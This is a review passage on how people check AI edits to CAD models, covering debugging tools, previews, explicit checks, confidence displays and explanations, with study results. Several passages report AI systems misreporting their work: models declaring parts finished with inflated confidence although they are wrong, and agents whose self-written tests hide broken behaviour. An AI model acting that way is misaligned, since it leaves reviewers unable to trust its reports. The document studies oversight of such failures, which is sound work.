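Hähnlein, Bernstein and Schulz (2024), in *Understanding and Supporting Debugging Workflows in CAD*, use a small block with two rounded top edges to illustrate a reference error, in which a later operation refers to the wrong piece of geometry. Narrowing the block from 1 cm to 0.8 cm causes no trouble. At 0.5 cm the block has a different set of edges, so the program has to infer which ones the designer wanted rounded, and it rounds all four. The program does not report the reference error. If a later operation then fails, the error message appears at that operation. In their example of an aircraft part, the message pointed to a fastener hole, but the fault was in an earlier step that had extruded the wrong face.

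In logs from 200 public Onshape documents, about 3% of edits made a later operation fail, and three quarters of the error messages concerned references. The median repair took under a minute, but this rose to four minutes when more than five operations separated the edit from the failure. The logs contain only failures that somebody noticed and fixed, so they don't measure silent errors that remain in the files.

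Hähnlein and colleagues built DeCAD, an add-on for Onshape, to help people find the faulty step. It rebuilds the part one operation at a time, once as it was before the edit and once as it is afterwards, and compares the two at every step:

difference at an operation = volume of (model after the edit − model before the edit)

A chart plots these values for each operation in order, and the first rise is usually a good place to look. For the plate, the chart would stay at zero for the solid block and jump to 383 mm³ at the cut. The user can then pick a few operations and see both versions of each, one above the other, with the cameras moving together. DeCAD can also overlay the versions, subtract them in both directions, and draw arrows from an operation to the geometry it uses.

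The chart's formula subtracts in only one direction, so it counts added material and ignores removed material. If the AI had widened the hole from 10 to 12 mm, the edit would have removed about 276 mm³, but the chart would show zero. A mass check would detect that change, although it doesn't detect the moved hole. The user could also see the change in the 3D view, if they had some reason to open it.

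Hähnlein and colleagues ran a lab study with thirteen people but analysed only six. They dropped the other seven after seeing them struggle with parametric CAD or with the differences between Onshape and their usual software. Four of the six had more than five years of CAD experience. Each participant had ten minutes to repair each of five faulty edits taken from real models, without reversing the edit or adding or removing operations. The researchers randomly assigned who could use DeCAD on each task.

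Hähnlein and colleagues report qualitative results, not success rates or repair times with and without DeCAD. Without the tool, people repeatedly undid and redid the edit and stepped through long runs of operations, while with it they made fewer and longer inspections. In one task, the first error message appeared 47 operations after the edit, and a participant used the chart to find an earlier step that had extruded an extra semicircle and left a bump on a straight edge. Several participants liked the solid subtraction because it showed what an operation had missed.

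The study also found, unexpectedly, that people often couldn't tell after a repair whether the part was now right. One said, "I don't know if I fixed it correctly. But it's not angry anymore." The chart reassured some of them because they could see that no further operation introduced a new difference. The study did not measure whether their confidence was justified.

DeCAD caused some confusion too. One participant had three versions of the part on screen and tried to fix an error while the edit was temporarily undone. Another found the reference arrows cluttered the view. The chart is much less useful when the edit is supposed to change the shape in an early step. If the designer asks for a plate 10 mm thick instead of 8, every step from the solid block onwards will differ, and a mistake in the hole adds only a little to a line that is already high.

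Unlike a reviewer of AI edits, these participants knew that something had gone wrong. Each task began with an edit that broke the part. A reviewer first has to decide whether there is anything to look for, and many AI edits will be fine.

### Seeing what depends on what

CADModelScope comes closer to a structural diff. It adds a map of the part's operations to Autodesk Fusion, with an arrow from each operation to the earlier ones it depends on. Operations that many others depend on appear as larger dots. A second view groups closely linked operations and labels each group with a picture of the geometry it makes. A third view shows the chain of operations that a selected operation depends on, and the chain that depends on it.

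It maps one version at a time, so it isn't quite a diff. Deng and colleagues propose comparing the maps of two versions so that a reviewer could see which functional parts of the model an edit affected, but they only sketch the idea and did not test it.

Deng and colleagues studied ten people with mechanical engineering backgrounds but left out two who could not make meaningful progress on the last two tasks without CADModelScope. The other eight were in two groups of four. One group used CADModelScope for the first two tasks and plain Fusion for the third, and the other group did the reverse. Each task had a ten-minute limit.

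| Task | With CADModelScope | Fusion alone |
|---|---|---|
| Find one sketch in a guitar with 191 operations | 253 seconds on average | 152 seconds on average |
| Collect the 23 operations that form the guitar's neck | 0.859 accuracy | 0.761 accuracy |
| Repair the unintended effects of an edit to a cooling pipe | 3 of 4 finished | 2 of 4 finished |

The first two differences are not statistically significant (p = 0.343 and p = 0.538), and the third is a difference of one person. Deng and colleagues report that people searched more methodically with the map. They also think its advantage would grow with larger models. They may be right, but a model with 191 operations is already fairly large, and the people with the map took longer.

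The cooling pipe task is the closest these studies come to reviewing an AI edit. Someone had changed a dimension, and the part was wrong even though the program had raised no error. Participants in both groups first spotted the unwanted shape by turning the model around and looking at it. The map helped afterwards, when they needed to trace the cause. Three of the four people without it blamed an unrelated sketch. Some people with the map made the same mistake, but they could follow the links and recover.

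In the neck task, the automatic grouping put three irrelevant operations in with the right ones, and three of the four people who used the tool included them without checking properly. This is a small example of an inspection aid causing overreliance. An AI system that sorts its own changes into "important" and "minor" could have the same effect, because reviewers would have little reason to look at the minor ones.

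### Why everyday CAD makes comparison hard

Much the same group at the University of Toronto studied CAD users' complaints about keeping several versions of a design in *Untangling the Timeline* (2026). Deng, Zhang and colleagues read 170 threads from seven online forums, including CAD program forums, model-sharing sites and general discussion boards. They sorted the problems into four categories: managing versions, keeping the history continuous, deciding what a version covers, and distributing versions among people and systems.

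Forum threads are good evidence that a problem exists but not of how common it is, because people rarely post about version comparisons that worked. The study also predates routine use of AI edits, but several of the obstacles it describes apply directly to people reviewing them.

CAD files are usually binary and proprietary, so a general-purpose program can't list the differences between two of them. The bigger difficulty is that a change to one dimension may spread through several parts and assemblies. Programmers can often accept one changed line of code and reject the next, but branches in CAD usually copy an entire model and don't let users choose individual changes to keep. A reviewer who likes four out of five changes in an AI edit may therefore have to accept or reject all five, or make the correction by hand.

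Exporting a part to a neutral format so that another program can open it also often strips out the parameters and history. If an AI system returns its edit in such a format, the reviewer can still make a geometric diff, but not a parametric or structural one. A reviewer could reasonably reject the edit for that alone, even if the new shape is perfect, because the next designer will not be able to change the part properly.

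The history can also be too detailed to help. Cloud-based CAD programs save versions automatically and continuously, and the Toronto researchers describe the result as dense but low in meaning. Someone who wants to know why a part changed has to work it out from the geometry. An AI agent that makes 60 small changes in a minute could make this much worse, unless the system saves one clearly labelled version before the edit and one after.

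An AI system can easily save those two versions because it can detect exactly when its edit starts. Deng and colleagues point out in the CADModelScope paper that conventional systems for managing product data mostly keep only major milestones. This limits where a tool like DeCAD can work. AI edits may have an advantage here over human edits whose starting points were not saved.

### Previews people like, and errors they miss

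A preview can save the reviewer from having to undo an edit. In the DisambVR study, previews helped people choose between interpretations of a request. InstructMesh, published in August 2026, uses them for a later decision, after the user has chosen an edit and wants to see what it will do.

*InstructMesh* (Faruqi, Hradilak and colleagues, 2026) lets users repair 3D models that an AI has generated from text or a picture. Such models can look convincing but be useless once printed, like a mug with a sealed lid. The user paints over the faulty region, then either types a request or chooses an operation and sets sliders. The system then shows added material in green and removed material in red. If the user confirms, it generates a new version of the model.

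This is an approximate geometric diff shown in advance. The preview displays a coarse grid of cubes, with 64 along each side. A generative model then turns the edited grid into a smooth surface and fills in detail, so the finished object can differ from what the user approved. On a plate 100 mm long, each cube would be about 1.6 mm wide. The 2 mm of metal beside the hole would be little more than one cube thick, which is far too coarse for judging whether it is strong enough. A parametric CAD program doesn't have this problem because it can compute and preview the exact result.

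In one of the two user studies, 12 people with no 3D modelling experience carried out 12 repairs each, six by typing and six with sliders. They rated each method on a seven-point scale:

| Average rating | Typing | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Effort (lower is better) | 2.67 | 3.25 |
| Accuracy | 5.00 | 5.17 |
| Control | 5.58 | 5.58 |
| Preview showed clearly what would happen | 6.67 | 6.75 |
| Preview helped me accept or revise | 7.00 | 6.75 |

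The differences between typing and sliders are small. Six participants preferred typing and six preferred sliders, and all 12 wanted both. Ratings of the preview are close to the maximum, and every participant gave it the top rating for helping them decide on typed edits.

Those ratings measure opinion. Every condition included the preview, so the study can't show what would have happened without it. Faruqi and colleagues also did not count how often people rejected a wrong edit at the preview stage. As in DisambVR, participants had the corrected model in front of them as a target, and people would probably like almost any preview under those conditions.

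The other study did measure how well people found faults, but it did not test the preview. Another 12 novices inspected five AI-generated models and then tried to repair them. They identified 90.4% of the faults experts had marked. Missing openings and stray lumps of material were among the easiest to see, and gaps or tears in the surface were the hardest. An expert judged 140 of the 156 repairs successful.

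Faruqi and colleagues report close agreement between the participants and the expert, who disagreed in only 11 cases (7.1%). In all 11, the participant thought the repair had worked and the expert did not. But only 16 repairs failed altogether, so participants mistook 11 of the 16 failures for successes, which would be an overreliance rate of about 69%. That rate is shaky because it is based on 16 cases and one expert's judgement, and people may be especially generous towards repairs they asked for themselves.

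All of these faults were visible on the surface. People may not discover that internal walls are too thin or that parts don't fit together until they prepare the model for printing or the print fails. Novices who are good at spotting a sealed mug might not notice that a bolt hole is too close to an edge.

### Adding explicit checks to a diff

The clearest evidence that reviewers need more than a diff comes from outside design. In *Self-Regression-Test*, Yi, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that rewrite their own "skills", which are saved instructions, tool calls and pieces of code that they reuse. An update can improve a skill for one job and break it for another. This resembles a CAD edit that moves the intended hole but breaks something downstream, although someone reviewing a skill reads text rather than inspecting a shape.

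Their system turns records of a skill's past successes and failures into a set of tests, eight by default. Some tests check the result, some check that the agent still carries out necessary intermediate steps, and some check for known mistakes. Testing the intermediate steps matters because an update can drop one without changing the answer on most inputs. In one example, an agent stops removing duplicate documents before ranking them, and nobody would notice until a search returned many duplicates.

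Eighteen graduate students in software engineering each judged 60 updates, half of them harmful. Sometimes they saw only the diff, and sometimes they also saw either three raw records of what the agent had done or the tests and whether each had passed. The order varied between students, and the correct answers came from a separate audit.

| What the reviewer saw | Correct decisions | Median time | Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) |
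|---|---|---|---|
| Diff only | 54.8% | 95.2 seconds | 0.34 |
| Diff and raw records | about 67% | 82.7 seconds | 0.46 |
| Diff and tests | 84.6% | 61.4 seconds | 0.61 |

The middle accuracy figure is the average of the scores for harmful updates (68.0%) and harmless ones (66.2%). Kappa measures how much the reviewers agreed with one another, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

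Half the updates were harmful, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Reviewers with only a diff spent a minute and a half on each update and did barely better than that. The raw records improved accuracy somewhat, and the tests improved it much more. With the tests, reviewers also finished about a third faster than with the diff alone.

The tests reduced both kinds of error. According to Yi and colleagues, reviewers accepted 18.0% of harmful updates with only the diff and 7.4% with the tests. These figures don't quite match the share of harmful updates the same reviewers correctly flagged, 57.3% with only the diff and 85.1% with the tests, which would leave 42.7% and 14.9% unflagged. Overreliance fell by more than half by either measure, and so did the rate at which reviewers wrongly flagged harmless updates.

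Yi and colleagues also tested the automatic system by itself on the pool of 600 updates from which the experiment's updates were drawn. It missed 11% of the harmful updates and blocked 8% of the harmless ones, so it was right about 90% of the time with no human involved. Reviewers who could see the test results did slightly worse, at 84.6%. Much of their improvement may have come from trusting the "passed" or "failed" results rather than from understanding the diff better.

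That would be sensible if the tests were good. But reviewers are there to catch faulty updates that the tests miss, and the experiment does not report how many of those they caught. If they caught very few, the company could drop the review and save 61 seconds per update.

Designers could write the same three kinds of check for the plate:

- result: at least 5 mm of metal remains between the hole and the edge, and the hole still lines up with the one in the bracket;
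- construction: a dimension from the left side still controls the position of the hole;
- known mistake: the edit has not deleted the original hole and replaced it with one at fixed coordinates.

Together they would catch the thin strip of metal, the forgotten bracket and the lost dimension, while no single diff in the earlier table catches all three. No study has yet shown that designers make better decisions with such a list, and the gain seen for software updates is a poor guide to how much it would help them. CAD reviewers can at least see the shape, so they should do better than chance with the diff alone. On the other hand, most parts don't come with a record of past successes and failures from which a program could write the checks, so somebody has to know, for example, that the plate needs 5 mm.

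The timing of the checks matters as well. Yi and colleagues had their system repair updates that had failed a test. When the tests stayed fixed during the repair, 9% of the accepted versions still broke old behaviour, compared with 24% when the system wrote new tests after seeing the repaired update. The designer or a separate program should therefore set the checks before an AI edits a part, rather than letting the AI write them afterwards.

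Fixed checks can also block correct changes. When Yi and colleagues deliberately recorded faulty behaviour as correct for 60 skills, the resulting tests blocked 31% of the correct fixes. A rule for retiring tests that contradicted a known correct answer reduced this to 8%. CAD checks will need a similar rule, because many designs are changed on purpose. For example, a check that a hole stays 12 mm from the left side might have been right last month, but it would reject every correct response to "move the hole closer to the edge".

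## Using confidence and uncertainty displays to decide where to look

Fixed checks only cover faults that someone thought of in advance. The designer still has to look for the others, but when an AI makes a hundred edits in an afternoon, there is too little time to look closely at every edit. An uncertainty display could help the designer choose which ones to examine. It might be a percentage beside each edit, a "low confidence" label, or shading on a hole that the AI moved.

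There appears to be no published test of whether showing confidence or uncertainty helps engineers catch wrong edits to a design model. One recent study compares AI systems' stated confidence with measurements of the CAD parts they built. The studies of how people use confidence scores involve other tasks, mostly programming, answering medical questions and guessing strangers' incomes.

### Three uncertainties in one edit

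In the plate example, the AI moved the hole 5 mm and left 2 mm of metal beside it. That edit could be wrong because the designer meant something else, the AI made the change badly, or the part will break.

| Uncertainty | In the plate | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| What the designer meant | Which edge, how far, and whether the bracket hole moves too | Ask the designer |
| Whether the geometry is right | Whether the hole is 7 mm from the side and still tied to it | Measure the model |
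| Whether the part will perform | Whether 2 mm of metal can carry the load | Calculate or simulate |

A single confidence score combines the chances that an edit matches the request, has correct geometry and can carry the load. Suppose one edit has a 90% chance of matching the request, a 99% chance of correct geometry if it does, and a 60% chance of carrying the load if both are right. Its combined score would be 53%. Another edit with chances of 60%, 99% and 90% would also score 53%, even though the first edit needs a strength calculation and the second needs a question to the designer. A system that estimates only the geometry would be worse, because it would show 99% for both.

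Measuring a part may not resolve an ambiguity in the request. In a November 2026 benchmark, *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026), four AI models wrote CAD code for 13 tasks, two of which were edits to existing parts. One task was to build an L-shaped bracket with a 60 × 40 mm base and an 8 mm wall. The bracket is 40 mm deep if the wall stands inside the base and 48 mm deep if it stands outside. The grading program used 40 mm, but a practising engineer who marked 81 of the parts without seeing the program's verdicts used 48 mm. The engineer and the program disagreed on 14 parts, 10 of which were this bracket.

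For performance, engineers already have a good way to express uncertainty. *Surrogate Assisted Pedestrian Protection Design via a Foundation Model Orchestrated Workflow* (2026) describes a statistical model that predicts, in milliseconds, how badly a car design would injure a pedestrian's legs. A full simulation takes hours. Each prediction comes with a margin:

interval = prediction ± q

The researchers find the margin, q, by comparing predictions with known results for a separate set of designs and taking the size of error that 95% of those predictions stay within. For one load on the thigh bone, q is 61.8 newton metres. If the safety limit were 300, a design with a prediction of 200 would be comfortably below it, while one with a prediction of 270 would need the full simulation. The margin is in the same units as the limit, so a designer can use it directly. But it is reliable only for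 designs that resemble the ones used to set it, and an AI edit may well produce an unusual design.

### Choosing 30 edits out of 100

Suppose an AI makes 100 edits, 20 of them wrong, and the reviewer has time to check 30. The reviewer checks the 30 with the lowest confidence scores and accepts the other 70 unseen. If the scores are useful, those 30 might include 15 of the wrong edits. A random 30 would include about 6 (20% of 30).

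| How the reviewer picks 30 edits | Wrong edits checked | Wrong edits accepted unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest confidence, useful score | 15 | 5 |
| At random | about 6 | about 14 |

The score makes the reviewer's time two and a half times as productive, but five wrong edits still go through, so overreliance is 25% even if the reviewer never makes a mistake. If the reviewer also accepts 40% of the wrong edits they do check, as in the earlier example, another six go through, which raises overreliance to 11 out of 20, or 55%.

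If the last five wrong edits are scattered evenly through the 70 high-confidence edits, the reviewer has to check 14 more edits to find each one. Checking a few of the 70 at random is still worthwhile, because otherwise nobody will learn whether the group includes five wrong edits or fifteen.

This example depends only on the order of the scores. Scores are calibrated if edits given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. If the AI gave every edit in this batch 80%, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores wouldn't help a reviewer choose which edits to check. Scores of 99% for every right edit and 97% for every wrong one would be badly calibrated but would separate the two groups perfectly. A reviewer with a fixed amount of time mainly needs scores that rank right edits above wrong ones. Calibration matters more when the reviewer has to decide whether an edit is safe to accept without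 checking it.

The order of review should also depend on how much harm an error could cause. For example, reviewers should check a part that holds up an engine and has a 5% chance of error before a decorative edge with a 40% chance.

### Stated confidence and measured parts

Is the confidence of current AI systems good enough for this? Rodrigues and colleagues asked each model to state a confidence when it reported a part finished, and a program then measured the part. These are the results when the models wrote the code once, with no chance to measure what it produced:

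| Model | Average stated confidence | Parts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99% | 36% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 100% | 85% |

DeepSeek's scores would be little help in the example above. They average 99% even though nearly two thirds of the parts are wrong, so most of the wrong parts must have very high scores. These models are weaker than the best ones now available, and each made only 39 attempts, so the figures for a current system could be quite different.

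The scores became more useful when the AI had to measure its own work. In a second version of the test, the program ran the code and reported the part's dimensions, hole positions and volume, without revealing what they should have been. The AI could not declare a part finished until it had seen the final version's measurements. "Silent failures", in which the AI reports success and delivers a valid solid with something measurably wrong, fell from 22 out of 156 attempts to 5. Among parts the AI declared finished, the share that were correct rose from 64% to 96%. Stated confidence also became more accurate for all four models.

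Most of the improvement came from the rule about when to declare success. When the AI got the same measurements but could declare a revised part finished before seeing its dimensions, 14 of the 156 attempts were silent failures and only 68% of its claims were right.

When the doubt is about geometry, the display should probably show a measurement rather than a confidence percentage. "2.0 mm between hole and edge" is more useful to a reviewer than "97% confident", and the CAD program can calculate that distance exactly.

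### What people do with a score

Research on confidence displays usually starts from *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020; not the Zhang team behind the building-model tests). In its experiment, 72 people used eight facts about a person, such as age and occupation, to guess whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own guess, then chose between it and the AI's. Half of them saw the AI's confidence, in the form "correct 8 times out of 10".

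Without the confidence score, people chose the AI's answer about equally often whether it was likely to be right or had only about an even chance. With the score, they chose the AI's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, so their reliance was better calibrated (p < 0.001), but their final answers were no more accurate. In a follow-up, nine people saw an explanation of each prediction instead of a score. Neither calibration nor accuracy improved, though the sample was too small to support a firm conclusion.

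Better calibration did not help because people had no better answer to use when a low score correctly led them to doubt the AI. People alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people. A designer is better placed to resolve uncertainty about what a request meant, because the designer knows what they meant. When the uncertainty is about whether 2 mm of steel will hold, a designer who just looks harder at the screen may do no better than the AI.

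More elaborate displays don't necessarily help. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) asked 196 people to judge systems that recognise handwritten digits. One group saw only accuracy figures. The other also saw a coloured map of the system's certainty across images, with examples. The map did not make people significantly more satisfied or more trusting. Newen and colleagues report that people mistrusted the map more, but the difference falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.070).

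Plain figures helped people judge the systems better than one might expect. One system scored 99% on one test and 80% on another, while a second scored 95% and 90%. People trusted the second system more, rightly, because the first had probably memorised its examples. The 99% figure alone would have pointed them to the wrong system. This somewhat supports showing a designer two or three separate numbers instead of one.

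Showing uncertainty can also make people less confident without making them better at the task. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people reported less confidence in their decisions when they saw a forecast's uncertainty, and their confidence was not significantly related to how well they did the task.

Engineers may react differently, but there is little evidence. The closest experiment is *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone* (2025), in which people chose between AI-generated designs. Those who saw only performance figures picked the best designs more reliably than those who also saw a picture of each design. The experiment didn't test uncertainty displays, so it only suggests that adding visuals can distract people from good numbers. *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction* (2025) presents a tool in which a language model was given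 the uncertainty of each performance prediction. The model only sometimes included this in its messages to the designer, and the paper leaves better ways of communicating it to future work.

### Highlighting the doubtful part

A reviewer can use a score for a whole edit to decide which edit to open, but not where to look inside it. Highlighting individual features could show where to look, if the highlights mark the features that need checking.

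Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested two ways of choosing what to highlight in AI-written code. Thirty programmers each corrected three pieces of code, with up to ten minutes for each. One piece had no highlights. Another highlighted the words and symbols to which the AI had given a low probability when it wrote them. The third highlighted what programmers were likely to change. The researchers had earlier asked other programmers to fix the same code, and they highlighted whatever at least four out of six had edited.

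| Average | No highlights | Low AI probability | Likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |

People were significantly faster with the "likely to need editing" highlights than with the low-probability ones, but the difference from no highlights was not quite significant (p = 0.066). The difference in tests passed was not significant. The clearest effect was on where people made changes. When code likely to need editing was highlighted, people changed or deleted 65% of it, compared with 47% when it wasn't highlighted. For low-probability code the figures were 26% and 23%, so those highlights hardly changed what people did.

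The low-probability highlights failed because an AI can assign a low probability to a choice that doesn't matter. When it names a new variable, many names would do, so each has a low probability. The same happens often in CAD. For example, an AI could make the hole in the plate with a "hole" command or by cutting a circle, and highlighting that choice would waste the reviewer's time.

The better highlights had an unfair advantage, as Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge, because they came from people who had already fixed the same code. A CAD company could approximate them with records of what designers change after accepting AI edits, but those records would only include mistakes that somebody noticed. If an AI replaces the plate's 12 mm dimension with fixed coordinates and nobody notices, the next such edit won't be highlighted either.

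Highlights also can't mark something that is missing. One piece of code lacked a line for a special case, and three of the nine people who had the better highlights on that task submitted it without the line. Similar numbers made the same mistake in the other conditions, so the highlights may not have caused it, but they didn't prevent it. One programmer said of unmarked code, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted." Like a diff, shading on a physical design wouldn't show that the AI had failed to move the bracket hole.

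### More detail, less checking

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) is the best test of how finely to divide the uncertainty. In the experiment, 192 people each received eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, an old OpenAI model. Half the AI answers were wrong. None of the participants worked in medicine, but they could open links in the answers or search the web before deciding.

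The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 48. One group saw no information about uncertainty, and one saw a single score for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram of the reasoning, with a score for each step. The last saw red shading on individual words, darker where the AI was less certain.

| Display | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Decisions correct | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
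|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 17% | 66% | 4.25 |
| One score | 55% | 23% | 62% | 4.09 |
| Reasoning steps | 52% | 18% | 65% | 3.96 |
| Words | 57% | 11% | 65% | 4.16 |

None of the displays significantly improved accuracy. Shading words made people agree with the AI more often, 73% of the time compared with 67% with no display. They accepted more right answers and apparently more wrong ones. The single score and the reasoning diagram lowered people's confidence in their own answers.

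The reasoning diagram had the most worrying effect. People who saw it opened a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people with no display, and they also searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a kind of check in itself. A designer might do the same with a neat panel of scores for "intent", "geometry" and "strength", and skip measuring the 2 mm of metal. Separating the three uncertainties still seems logical to me, but the panel should probably have a button beside each score that runs the measurement or simulation.

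The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of the level of detail. The word shading used the probability with which the AI had generated each word, while the other displays used scores that the AI stated when asked. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this choice by saying that real systems work this way, but it means the shading may have done badly for the same reason as the low-probability highlights in the programming study. They also did not correct the scores, and AI scores of this kind are often overconfident.

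### Borrowed confidence

A confidence score can also change how sure reviewers are of their own judgement. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the human-computer interaction conference CHI, 270 people guessed incomes in three rounds of 40. They worked alone in the first and third rounds. In the second, they saw the guesses of an AI that was right 80% of the time, with an average confidence of 80%.

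During the second round, people's confidence in their own guesses moved towards the AI's. In the third round, without the AI, their confidence was still closer to the AI's than at the start. Their accuracy did not change, and averaged 64% over the three rounds. Most people were already overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards its 80% confidence made them more overconfident. In the first round, more confident people were slightly more accurate (r = 0.17), but this link was no longer detectable in the later rounds.

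Li and colleagues hid the AI's confidence score on every question until people had made a judgement, but this did not stop people's own confidence from drifting towards the AI's over the round. The shift was smaller when people were told immediately whether each answer was right, and by the third round their confidence was not significantly closer to the AI's than it had been at the start. Designers rarely get such quick feedback, because a bad edit may go unnoticed until someone makes the part.

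Confident mistakes do a different kind of damage. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, had people judge whether an AI's answers to 60 invented questions were right, and bet up to 10 cents on each judgement. The AI's confidence was usually a good guide to whether it was right, but for one group, its answers to questions 11 to 15 were all wrong and shown with at least 70% confidence.

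People who had seen the AI make confident mistakes later bet about 5 cents at a time, compared with 7 cents for a group that had seen none. They earned 4.0 cents per question against the other group's 5.2, even though the AI had gone back to normal. Seeing the AI give five correct answers with very low confidence also reduced earnings, to 4.2 cents per question. A single confident mistake did not significantly change the bets, but three did.

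The paper's figures for how well people judged the answers are harder to interpret. In one comparison, the affected group was correct 78% of the time and the other group 89%. In another, the two groups were almost level by the last 20 questions, at 90% and 92%. The effect on judgment clearly didn't last as long as the low bets. The questions were also made up, so people could judge the answers only by the confidence score, whereas a designer can measure the part.

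### Warning people about the AI's limits

A developer could instead tell people in advance where the AI tends to fail. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tried this with 418 people in the UK who judged an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each assessment came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a picture of the areas that influenced the result. Before starting, some people saw examples of good or poor predictions. One group also learned that slightly rotating or blurring a photo could greatly change the AI's answer.

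That warning had a small effect, bringing people's case-by-case ratings of trust closer to the AI's actual performance in some analyses but not in others. The information people received at the start explained about 3% of the variation in how well those ratings matched performance, while the set of 15 cases they happened to see explained about 31%.

People also did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. They never found out which assessments were right, so they had little to learn from. A CAD program could provide this feedback by showing how earlier edits of the same kind turned out, such as "designers later corrected 6 of the last 20 hole moves on imported parts". Nobody seems to have tested whether that would change what designers check.

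## Judging the AI's explanation: when reasons raise confidence without raising accuracy

An AI system can also explain its edit. An explanation is anything the system offers in support of its output, such as the note "made room for the cable" beside the moved hole, highlighting on the faces it changed, a similar part, or a list of the steps it took. If the edit is wrong, a poor explanation could alert the reviewer, but a plausible one could just as easily persuade them to accept it.

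None of the studies below tested explanations of AI edits to a design model. In the closest one, engineers chose between finished parts. In the others, participants checked a web agent's answers, inspected circuit boards and chocolate bars, or solved puzzles.

### Engineers choosing between brackets

In *Adopting “blackbox” engineering advice* (Nandy, Herrera and Goucher-Lambert, 2025), 90 people each chose the better of two jet-engine brackets 30 times. All had taken at least one university mechanics course, and most were students. The brackets came from a public General Electric competition. Participants could rotate each bracket, see how it deformed under load, and read its mass and largest displacement (how far it bent) from a graph. In the first experiment, 33 people judged the brackets on those two measures. In the second, 57 people also had to consider how long each bracket would take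 to print.

Each pair came with a suggestion from a simulated AI. The researchers based these suggestions on sorting all 381 competition designs into layers. A design went in the top layer if no other design was at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. They then removed that layer, applied the same test to the remaining designs, and repeated this until none were left. A bracket from a higher layer counted as better. Two brackets from the same layer counted as a tie, usually because one was lighter and the other stiffer.

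Each person saw 15 right suggestions, 6 wrong ones and 9 ties in which the AI picked a bracket arbitrarily, so the AI was right in 71% of the pairs that had a right answer. About half the people in the second experiment also saw an example as an explanation. The example was another bracket from the same layer as the suggested one, described on screen as a similar design.

| Median participant | Two measures | Three measures | Three measures and an example |
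|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the better bracket | 76% | 76% | 75% |
| Agreed with the AI (ties excluded) | 57% | 62% | 62% |
| Rejected right suggestions | 27% | 24% | 27% |
| Accepted wrong suggestions | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| Followed arbitrary suggestions in ties | 78% | 45% | 44% |

The example had no detectable effect on people's choices. Overreliance was 33% without the example and 17% with it, but this difference was not statistically significant. Each person saw six wrong suggestions, so it amounts to accepting one of them instead of two.

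The examples may have lowered people's opinion of the AI. Those who saw them typically guessed that the AI was right 60% of the time, while the other groups guessed 70%, which was almost exactly its actual accuracy. The people who saw the examples were split 15 to 14 on whether they had helped.

This was probably a weak kind of explanation, because participants had to work out from one extra bracket and its graph that the AI gave every measure equal weight. One person did, but another saw "little correlation between the examples and the part". A sentence stating the rule would have been clearer, and it would have exposed a disagreement about how to weigh the measures. Several participants put strength first because the bracket has to hold up an aircraft engine. When they rejected a lighter, more flexible bracket for that reason, the scoring could count it as a mistake.

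### Did the engineers use the AI too little?

Nandy and colleagues conclude that people underused the suggestions, because they agreed with 57% to 62% of them when 71% were right. People did reject about a quarter of the right suggestions. But agreement below 71% is not in itself a sign of distrust. Someone who always chose the better bracket would agree with the AI exactly 71% of the time, and mistakes will usually pull that figure down. Suppose someone ignores the AI completely and picks the better bracket 76% of the time, whatever it suggests:

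agreement = (15/21 × 76%) + (6/21 × 24%) = 61%

The researchers observed something close to that, so the agreement figures fit people who paid little attention to the AI about as well as people who considered its advice and distrusted it.

The typical participant was right 75% or 76% of the time, which was also better than the 71% they would have scored by following every suggestion. Agreeing with the AI more often would have improved accuracy only if participants had accepted more of the right suggestions without accepting many more wrong ones.

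The experiments don't show whether the AI helped participants, because Nandy and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how people performed without it. The suggestions helped if the same people would have scored 70% alone, but did harm if they would have scored 80%.

The ties are better evidence that the suggestions had some influence. With two measures, the typical person followed seven of the nine arbitrary suggestions, when chance would give four or five. People probably used the AI as a tiebreaker, since they had little else to base a choice on if one bracket was much lighter and the other much stiffer. One of the most accurate participants described turning to the AI when the numbers didn't make the choice clear. With three measures, people followed only about four of the nine. Many of them said they ranked the measures by importance, so they could often decide for themselves.

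That contrast is less certain than it looks because the two experiments used different people and different pairs of brackets, and took place more than two years apart. Nandy and colleagues also tried looser definitions of a tie. The result with two measures held, but with three measures, people followed the AI more often than chance under one definition and less often than chance under another.

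Neither bracket is better overall, so following an arbitrary suggestion is not a mistake. But the designer's own priorities should decide a tie, and if an AI offers one of several equally good edits, the designer may accept it without noticing there was a choice.

### Reviewing an agent's record of its work

An AI agent that edits a CAD model can give a longer explanation by showing a record of everything it did. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) report three studies of how people use such records, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Their agent, Magentic-UI, carries out tasks in a web browser.

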